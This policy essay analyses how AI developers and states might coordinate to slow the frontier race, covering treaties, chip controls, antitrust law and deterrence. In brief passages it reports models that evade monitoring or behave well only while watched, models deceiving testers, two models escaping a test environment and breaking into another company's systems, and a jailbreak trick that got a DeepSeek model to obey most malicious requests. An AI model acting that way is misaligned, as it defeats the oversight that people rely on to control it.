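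These objections do not make the limit useless. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that make a model work. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure about, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because companies would work harder on everything else.

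A member of the evaluation group METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that perplexity has one advantage over the amount of computing used in training, because it also reflects gains in efficiency that let a developer get a better model from the same computing. Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add three measures: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies, since a developer could understate these measures too.

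### Why competition law gets in the way

Competition law may prevent companies from adopting such limits together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. Courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to limit output, and a joint promise by the leading AI companies to release weaker models or delay releases could look very much like such an agreement.

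Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust claim in the United States. An engineers' society forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so defendants could not argue that competition itself was unsafe.

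European law leaves more room, because it exempts an agreement that improves products or technology if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are no wider than necessary and real competition survives. In 1999 the European Commission applied this exemption to washing-machine makers who had agreed to stop producing their least energy-efficient models, although some machines would cost more as a result. A pact to withdraw unsafe AI would have a similar structure, since producers would jointly give up a cheaper but more harmful product.

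US statutes contain narrower exceptions that could serve as models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures and standards bodies from triple damages if they notify the government, but it doesn't legalise a joint limit on output. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies in government-sponsored agreements a defence against antitrust claims. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for government support because some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult.

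Any exemption would have to be narrow, or companies could use safety as an excuse to raise prices or shut out newcomers. For instance, it could let them agree on tests and capability limits approved by a public body, while leaving them to compete on everything else, including price. Companies can also set limits individually, which is how Kaplan describes OpenAI's suggestion. This is legally safer, but a company that does it has no assurance that its rivals will follow. Legislation would provide that assurance, and companies that merely obey a statute are not conspiring with each other.

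### What aviation and medicines suggest

A law changes rivals' incentives by penalizing haste. In the long-delay race, haste gains a country at most 3.2, so a certain fine larger than that makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only half of all offenders, the fine has to exceed 6.4, almost two thirds of the winner's prize of 10. Fines that large are hard to collect. A regulator that can keep a product off the market has a stronger threat, because it can take away the prize.

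Aviation regulators can keep unsafe aircraft out of service. A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner for passenger service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design, and the agency can ground aircraft already in use. Manufacturers compete on price and fuel consumption, but none can gain an advantage by skipping the required tests.

Medicines are a more extreme case. In 1937 more than 100 people died after an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent without testing it for safety. Congress responded the following year by requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962 it required proof that they worked. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the US or European approval system. A delay like that would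 ruin any AI company that accepted it alone. Drug companies can tolerate it because their rivals wait too, and because patents keep copies off the market while the companies recover their costs.

These industries show that binding rules can sustain a large premium for decades, but such rules can also fail. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to match a new Airbus, and the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019. An AI regulator would be similarly tempted to rely on the companies, because they employ many of the people who understand the systems.

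AI also differs from both products in ways that make regulation harder. An AI model may be out of date within a year, whereas an aircraft design stays in service for decades, so a test that takes several years is useless for AI. Investigators have a long record of crashes and side effects to learn from, but no record of AI catastrophes. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information they need, and that people may struggle to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A drug in a locked laboratory harms nobody outside it, but a developer can use a dangerous AI system internally for months before offering it for sale, and approval at release would come too late to prevent an accident during that time.

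### From testing models to limiting speed

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June he called for a system modelled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or private organisations under government inspection could run the tests, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also called for strong security and prompt reporting of incidents. The plan would not limit the speed of development, except for the time the tests take.

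A computing threshold can miss powerful models as training becomes more efficient. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

By September Amodei thought that testing was not enough. He estimated that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. As the first step in his plan, evaluators from outside organisations would work inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees. They would check the training process as well as the finished model and report incidents, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree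 on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic accepted the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but the limits on speed depend on coordination.

In November Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Faisal describes one way to limit it, which is to make companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before they use it for AI research.

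How much such a wait slows development depends on how long each model takes to produce its successor. If that takes 180 days and nothing else can proceed during the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8 per cent. If it takes 14 days, the same wait doubles the cycle. The rule therefore slows development only a little at first, and much more once progress becomes dangerously fast. It is weaker if companies can continue the research with their previous model, which may be almost as good.

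Members of the US Congress have put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. The publication Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they demand of a developer:

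- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on evaluation and the power to block, and it doesn't limit the speed of development.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval could delay a release, but the aim is to test safety.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties. It would also allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

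The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's November principles, and its liability rule would make developers pay for some of the harm that otherwise falls on outsiders. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is as long as the race lasts in Gan's main scenario.

Testing rewards better safety work, because a developer that finds a fast and safe method can go ahead. It fails if the evaluators don't know what to look for, or if the model behaves well only while they are watching. A speed limit still gives people more time when the tests are poor, but it delays useful and harmless systems along with dangerous ones. It also requires a measure of progress, which Kaplan and Pachocki disagree about.

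### Developers outside the rules

These arrangements bind only developers who sign the agreement or fall under the law. A government has some power over foreign companies that want to sell to its citizens, as it does with foreign medicines, because it can refuse them a licence and fine local businesses that use their models. It has much less power over a model whose weights anyone can download, and almost none over sales in other countries, where a provider that skips the precautions can still undersell one that takes them.

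The windfall clause is the most vulnerable to holdouts, because in Bova and colleagues' version it doesn't take effect if even one competitor refuses to sign. OpenAI's limits would cover only the companies that accept them, and the three US bills would not restrict what a laboratory in China trains for use in China. Amodei's September plan includes authoritarian states, but only as far as governments can reach agreement with them and verify that they comply.

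Developers outside a rule undermine a limit on speed more than they undermine a short safety test. Suppose the companies under a rule are eight months ahead of a developer outside it, and the rule halves their rate of progress. If the outsider keeps going at the old rate, it gains half a month on them every month and catches up after 16 months. If the rule lasts longer than that, the outsider takes the lead unless it slows down too. A government cannot order a slowdown beyond its own borders, so it would have to obtain one by treaty or by pressure.

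## The case for an international agreement

Advocates of an international agreement argue that strict rules in one country mainly shift the dangerous work to developers in another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe. They think that could take decades.

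Even careful states will disagree about what is safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the least cautious state may decide the outcome for all. Suppose ten states each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead with the system is about 40 per cent. A national regulator can overrule a mistaken company, but states have no regulator above them, so they would have to bind one another by agreement.

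### Four designs

Most proposals follow one of four patterns, though a real agreement could combine them.

| Design | What it restricts | When it applies | Who checks | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | At once, perhaps for decades | US and Chinese inspectors, a technical body, intelligence services | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
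| Conditional treaty | Development beyond an agreed danger sign | Once the sign appears | Auditors chosen in advance | An order to pause, with penalties for refusal |
| Inspection agency | Breaches of standards that members have accepted | Continuously | International inspectors | A report to a political body, which decides |
| Joint project | Frontier development outside the project | At once | Members' staff inside the project, inspectors elsewhere | Much the same as under a cap |

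MIRI's draft treaty would ban any AI training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations, so that developers couldn't avoid the ban by improving an old model. The treaty would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use models that already exist.

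The treaty also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, someone training in secret on a cluster of the permitted size would need four years to reach the banned level, but only about two weeks to reach 10²² operations. The chip limit therefore does much less to stop smaller unapproved runs.

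A fixed cap becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match a present-day run of 10²⁶ in a little over four years. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, suggests that efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would shorten that to two years or less. The treaty therefore also bans research into better methods for building general AI systems, a measure its drafters dislike but consider unavoidable.

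An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Once the council calls for an inspection of a suspected secret site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council acts only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries' intelligence services run their own checks.

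### Waiting for a danger sign

Members of a conditional treaty give up little unless the danger turns out to be real. They agree on a warning sign, such as a model that deceives its testers or AI that does most AI research unaided, and on the restrictions that will follow. Until the sign appears, they carry on as before. A government that never expects to see the sign can therefore join almost as readily as one that expects it next year. A 2025 proposal by Scholefield, Martin and Barten would require audits of AI development above a computing threshold and allow an international network of AI safety institutes to order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

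Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a sign of danger before making an agreement. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so the sign may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another. By then chips will also have spread further, and governments may have built secret facilities.

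The delay between the sign that triggers restrictions and the restrictions themselves also matters. IFP reports that the length of software task AI models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, if inspectors needed 14 months to start, models would by then be completing tasks four times as long. Members could prepare the inspections in advance, but they would have to do that work before knowing whether it was needed. The country closest to the threshold would also have the most reason to deny that anyone had crossed it.

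### An agency or a joint project

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. It can't punish states itself, but it can report them to the UN Security Council. According to the 2023 draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had expressed support for a similar organisation for AI.

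Such an agency could start with modest tasks, such as checking that developers test their models and protect them from theft, before states agree on any cap. But its inspectors would need a standard to apply. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, whereas nobody, as Scher and colleagues point out, knows how to align very advanced AI, including an international standards body. An agency that certified systems against an inadequate standard could make everyone overconfident.

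A joint project would replace the competitors with a single developer owned by several states. In 1946 the United States proposed something like this for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI systems. Such a project could accept a large cost premium because no rival could undersell or overtake it.

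That advantage disappears if anyone outside the consortium can still build frontier AI, so a joint project needs much the same worldwide ban and inspections as a cap. Members must also agree who controls the finished system, and a member that leaves can use what its scientists have learned to start its own project. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety might succeed even if the more ambitious schemes fail, because it would improve the chance that whoever first deploys superintelligence knows how to align it.

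### What would make states join

MIRI's draft offers members a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons keep access to peaceful nuclear technology. Members could use supervised data centres for permitted purposes, such as medical AI, and would get help with their security. Non-members would have no access to AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and might face sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to follow once the United States and China have joined.

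Refusing to sell chips is a strong threat because few companies can make the best ones, most of them in Taiwan. But a state that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them, so an agreement would have to cover rentals as well as sales. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its leading model, Kimi K3, on restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service.

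The threat also works poorly on China, which already faces American export controls and makes some of its own chips. Easier access to chips might be a better incentive, but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its restrictions just before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026.

Sharing revenue would reduce what a country loses by coming second, as the windfall clause does for companies. In the long-delay race between two countries, the winner gets 10 and the loser 2. If they agree that the winner will pay the loser 2, the prizes become 8 and 4. A country that races against a careful rival then gets 5.6 instead of 7.2, so it does better by being careful too, which gives it 6.0. Any payment above 1.5 turns this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

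With a payment of 2, each country still needs to be 80 per cent confident that the other will be careful. It must also believe that the winner will pay. By then the winner would have AI able to replace most human thinking, and the loser might have no way to collect.

### A request from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. They added that society might need more time, but that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

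More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan. One of their reasons was OpenAI's recent disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Even so, the signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

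Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow the race because nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. In a stag hunt, such knowledge could supply some of the trust cooperation needs. However, the statement does not bind the companies to anything or specify what the tools should be.

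The think tank IFP found that some parts of the statement's reasoning are better supported than others. There is good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work of AI research. It is less clear that this has sped up progress overall, since measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP considers the dangers plausible enough to prepare for, but finds the word "pacing" too vague to guide policy.

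It proposes a more specific version, in which experts would identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety research or into putting existing AI to wider use. Capabilities might still grow much faster than they do today. People who disagree about how far automation will go could accept the same threshold, since it would impose no burden if nobody reached it.

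IFP wants the United States to use its official talks with China to draft shared guidelines for these risks and to discuss how each side could check the other. It also recommends tighter controls on chip sales to China, to extend an American lead that it estimates at about eight months. It argues that a longer lead would give Washington more time and bargaining power. But the controls could persuade Beijing that the guidelines are a way of holding China back.

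### What China has said about joint limits

Chinese officials have spoken more favourably of international coordination than the Trump administration has, but they have been vague about limits. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The same month, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, met in Shanghai and called for verifiable red lines that AI systems must not cross. Their appeal is closer to a treaty than Li's proposal is, but they did not speak for their governments.

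American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. In September 2026 China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' nearly identical announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits but don't mention a limit on development.

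The difference between the governments was clearer when their presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. President Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

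The meeting produced little that would restrain a developer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, without saying what they were. Before the meeting, Bessent had described plans to share methods of testing models, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue carried no commitment to slow development. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

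China may have an interest in going further. A cap on training would make America's advantage in chips less valuable, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. But a country that is behind can call for coordination without giving up much, so Xi's words are weak evidence that China would accept inspectors in its data centres.

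### Whether rivals could trust each other

The main objection to all these designs is that no state could trust the others to comply. The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Each might then start a secret project for fear that the other already had one.

Advocates argue that an agreement needs checks that work without trust. IFP points out that the United States and the Soviet Union used such checks to cooperate on nuclear non-proliferation while competing in almost everything else. MIRI's draft combines inspections with protection and asylum for whistleblowers, because people working on a secret project may fear superintelligence themselves.

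The checks don't have to catch every violation to discourage cheating. In the long-delay race, a country gets 6.0 if it complies and 7.2 if it cheats and nobody notices. If it cheats and its rival finds out in time to speed up too, both get 4.0. A country therefore gains on average by cheating only if the chance of being discovered in time is below 37.5 per cent.

That figure depends on how dangerous the country thinks the race is. If it expects half as much harm from haste, the chance of discovery has to be at least 69 per cent to deter it. If it expects no harm, even certain discovery leaves it no worse off than if it had complied, because it doesn't mind going back to the race. Inspections could not hold such a country to the agreement without sanctions or some other penalty.

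Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet worried enough to sign their treaty. They suggest starting with openness and confidence-building, and adding restrictions as political support grows. They also accept that the finished agreement could fail, because a few researchers working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers might escape notice, and a single success could be catastrophic. Leaders who suspected such a project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

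## The case for holding a lead and deterring rivals

Some people who take the danger seriously think it would be a mistake to wait for a broad agreement. They want a careful developer, or a group of careful countries, to get far enough ahead to afford precautions without anyone's consent. Amodei argued for this in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). If every company in the democracies slowed down, he wrote, authoritarian states "would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a promise. (He thought biological weapons might be an exception, since even dictatorships fear bioterrorism.)

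Instead, he proposed to slow those states for a few years by denying them advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Democracies could then use that time to build AI more carefully.

### What a lead can pay for

A leading developer can delay for at most as long as its lead before the nearest rival catches up. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined being two years ahead and spending six months on safety, which would leave a lead of 18 months. If the leader instead slowed to three quarters of its former pace, it would take two years to lose the same six months of its lead.

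Theft can shrink a lead much faster than caution does. If a rival steals a model that the leader finished three months ago, and has the chips to run it, the rival is about three months behind, even if it had been two years behind. Rivals can also train models on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. A rival may also speed up its own work. If it works 50% faster, it covers 24 months of progress in 16 months.

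Whether the remaining time is enough depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a large lead might cover that. In Gan's model, the common rule that made the race much safer lengthened it by 51 months, which is longer than any lead that anyone expects. Scher and colleagues think the work could take decades.

A country's lead also doesn't protect a company from its domestic rivals. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Google's newest model close behind. If one of these companies had stopped for six months because America was ahead of China, the other two would have passed it. Amodei therefore wants a common legal framework for companies within the democracies. A national lead cannot replace such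 a framework, but it can give the framework time to work.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. In May 2026 Anthropic put the gap at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Kyle Chan told a US House committee much the same in April, and IFP's figure of about eight months is consistent with both. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model scores about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. This is only indirect evidence of the gap between Chinese and American models, because Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models private.

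Test scores suggest that the gap between American and Chinese models is narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the figure at around 3 per cent by October. These percentages don't translate directly into months of lead, because scores bunch together when the best models approach the top of a test, even if one is still much better at harder work.

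The gap in computing power is much larger. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It covers two American policies and two levels of success for China's chip industry.

| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
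|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent chips from US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on sales, smuggling and rentals | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group puts the computing advantage in 2027 at sixfold without the strict controls. That advantage can give a lead of only several months because training methods keep improving. A developer with a sixth of the leader's computing can match today's best model once methods are six times as efficient. That takes about 20 months at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, and about nine months at the faster rate IFP suggests.

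On the same reasoning, a twelvefold advantage gives a lead of 13 to 27 months, close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by tightening controls. But the calculation assumes that the follower doesn't add computing power and can't steal or distil the leader's models. If it did any of these, the lead would be shorter.

### Chip controls and a coalition of democracies

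The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Amodei thinks this may be the most important single measure available, because China is several years behind in making such chips in quantity. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia. Other Chinese companies rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote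 Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although many American-owned buyers there are exempt.

But Washington has also loosened its controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Rhodium Group expects Washington to keep wavering, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation.

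Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, argued that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner and that America should keep China dependent on Nvidia instead. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chipmaking years before the controls began, with little success at the most advanced level. Rhodium Group's figures partly support both positions. Strict enforcement makes a large difference in 2027, but by 2030 the outcome depends mostly on how well China's factories do. Controls are therefore most valuable if Amodei is right that the critical period will come within a few years. If it comes later, the United States may have used up its advantage too early.

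In June 2026 Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition around the supply of chips. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and refuse to use AI for repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, aiming to make membership increasingly attractive. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join, and the lead would have produced a broad agreement on terms set by the countries that were ahead.

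Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar proposal in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a lead, "cash in" part of it to get safety right, and then use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps of this plan. China might start a war before the United States reached that position, and might not give in afterwards. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home. Amodei shares the last worry and would ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and propaganda within democracies.

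The argument also depends on the leader being more careful than its rivals. Anthropic offers some evidence that American companies are. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When US government evaluators used a common trick to get past models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These results are better evidence about misuse and openness than about who could control a superintelligent system. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors were weaker.

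Even a careful leader gains time for safety only if it chooses to use some of its lead for that instead of getting further ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A lead in capability also doesn't stop customers from buying cheaper models. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are slightly less capable than American ones but still win many customers abroad because they cost less.

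### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Deterrence could restrain a careless rival even if nobody has a secure lead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals threaten to disable the project before it succeeds. Each state knows the others would do this, so none tries.

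They argue that rivals would have good reason to act against the bid, because a state that kept control of its superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and a state that lost control would put everyone in danger. They also reject an all-out race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

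The threat of sabotage can deter a country even if the sabotage might fail. In the long-delay race described earlier, a hasty country gets 7.2 against a careful rival, and 6.0 if it is careful too. Suppose successful sabotage would leave the hasty country with only the loser's prize of 2. Being hasty is then worse than being careful if the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 23 per cent. If the winner's prize is 100 instead of 10, the chance has to exceed 43 per cent. Deterrence is therefore hardest in the races it is meant for, where states believe that the winner will take almost everything.

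To carry out the threat, a rival must notice the bid in time, decide to act and succeed. If the chances of these steps are 80, 70 and 60 per cent, the rival has about a 34 per cent chance of completing all three. That would deter a country competing for the smaller prize, but not one competing for the larger prize.

Each of these steps is doubtful. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A project aimed at military dominance may look much like a commercial one, especially if the decisive progress happens inside a company. States that expect sabotage also have a reason to hide and disperse their work, which makes the warning signs harder to read. The threat restrains a state only if it believes it will be left alone when it holds back, and it can't be sure of this without a clear line between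 ordinary development and a bid for dominance.

Governments may also be unwilling or unable to act. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and say it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that the proposal needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

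If governments did become convinced that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, the danger would be escalation. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war. Taiwan makes the problem worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. Rivals may not be deterred by a threat that seems too dangerous to carry out, but a government that is ready to carry out its threat could start a war by mistake.

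Deterrence also conflicts with the strategy of holding a lead. Beijing could see the commanding American lead that Anthropic wants as the bid for dominance that sabotage is supposed to prevent. The threat of sabotage applies only to sudden and obvious bids. No state is likely to risk a war because a rival's companies are selling cheaper and less careful AI.

### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

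Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He was writing about companies, but the same problem arises between countries. Suppose the leader is 24 months from building a dangerous kind of AI and its rival is 32 months away. The leader can finish its system and then hold it back for nearly eight months of safety work before the rival finishes.

| What happens | Leader finishes | Rival finishes | Longest pause for safety |
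|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their present pace | Month 24 | Month 32 | 8 months |
| Only the leader works a third faster | Month 18 | Month 32 | 14 months |
| Both work a third faster | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Chip controls slow the rival by a fifth | Month 24 | Month 40 | 16 months |

If only the leader speeds up, the rival still finishes in month 32, so the world gets no extra time. But researchers get to spend more of the time before then with the finished system. This could be worth a lot if Amodei is right that earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If the rival speeds up as well, the effort to get ahead shortens the pause and makes the dangerous systems arrive sooner. Slowing the rival has neither drawback, provided the rival doesn't respond by spending more.

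It is unclear how China would respond. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. That supports the warning by Rendall and colleagues that American talk of a race could start one. But even without that national goal, Chinese companies could stay a few months behind the frontier, which would limit how long an American developer could safely pause.

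Controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei's September plan called for coordination with China but also asked Washington to deny it chips. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports the hostile reply from China's commerce ministry. Anthropic believes safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to restrict trade to obtain limits that bind both countries. The threat can produce a deal only if China believes that accepting limits will bring relief, so the United States would have to be willing to give up some of the advantage the controls were meant to protect.

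## The case against coordinated restraint

Opponents of coordinated restraint reject it for different reasons. Some think catastrophe is unlikely or safety need not cost much. *Radical Optionality* (2026), for example, proposes measures to prepare governments to respond to AI. These measures would cost taxpayers money but place only a negligible burden on AI companies. Other opponents accept that the danger is large and safety expensive, but expect coordination to make matters worse. New evidence of danger might persuade people who think catastrophe is unlikely, but it would do less to persuade those who already expect danger and distrust whoever would enforce the restraint.

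### AI as a normal technology

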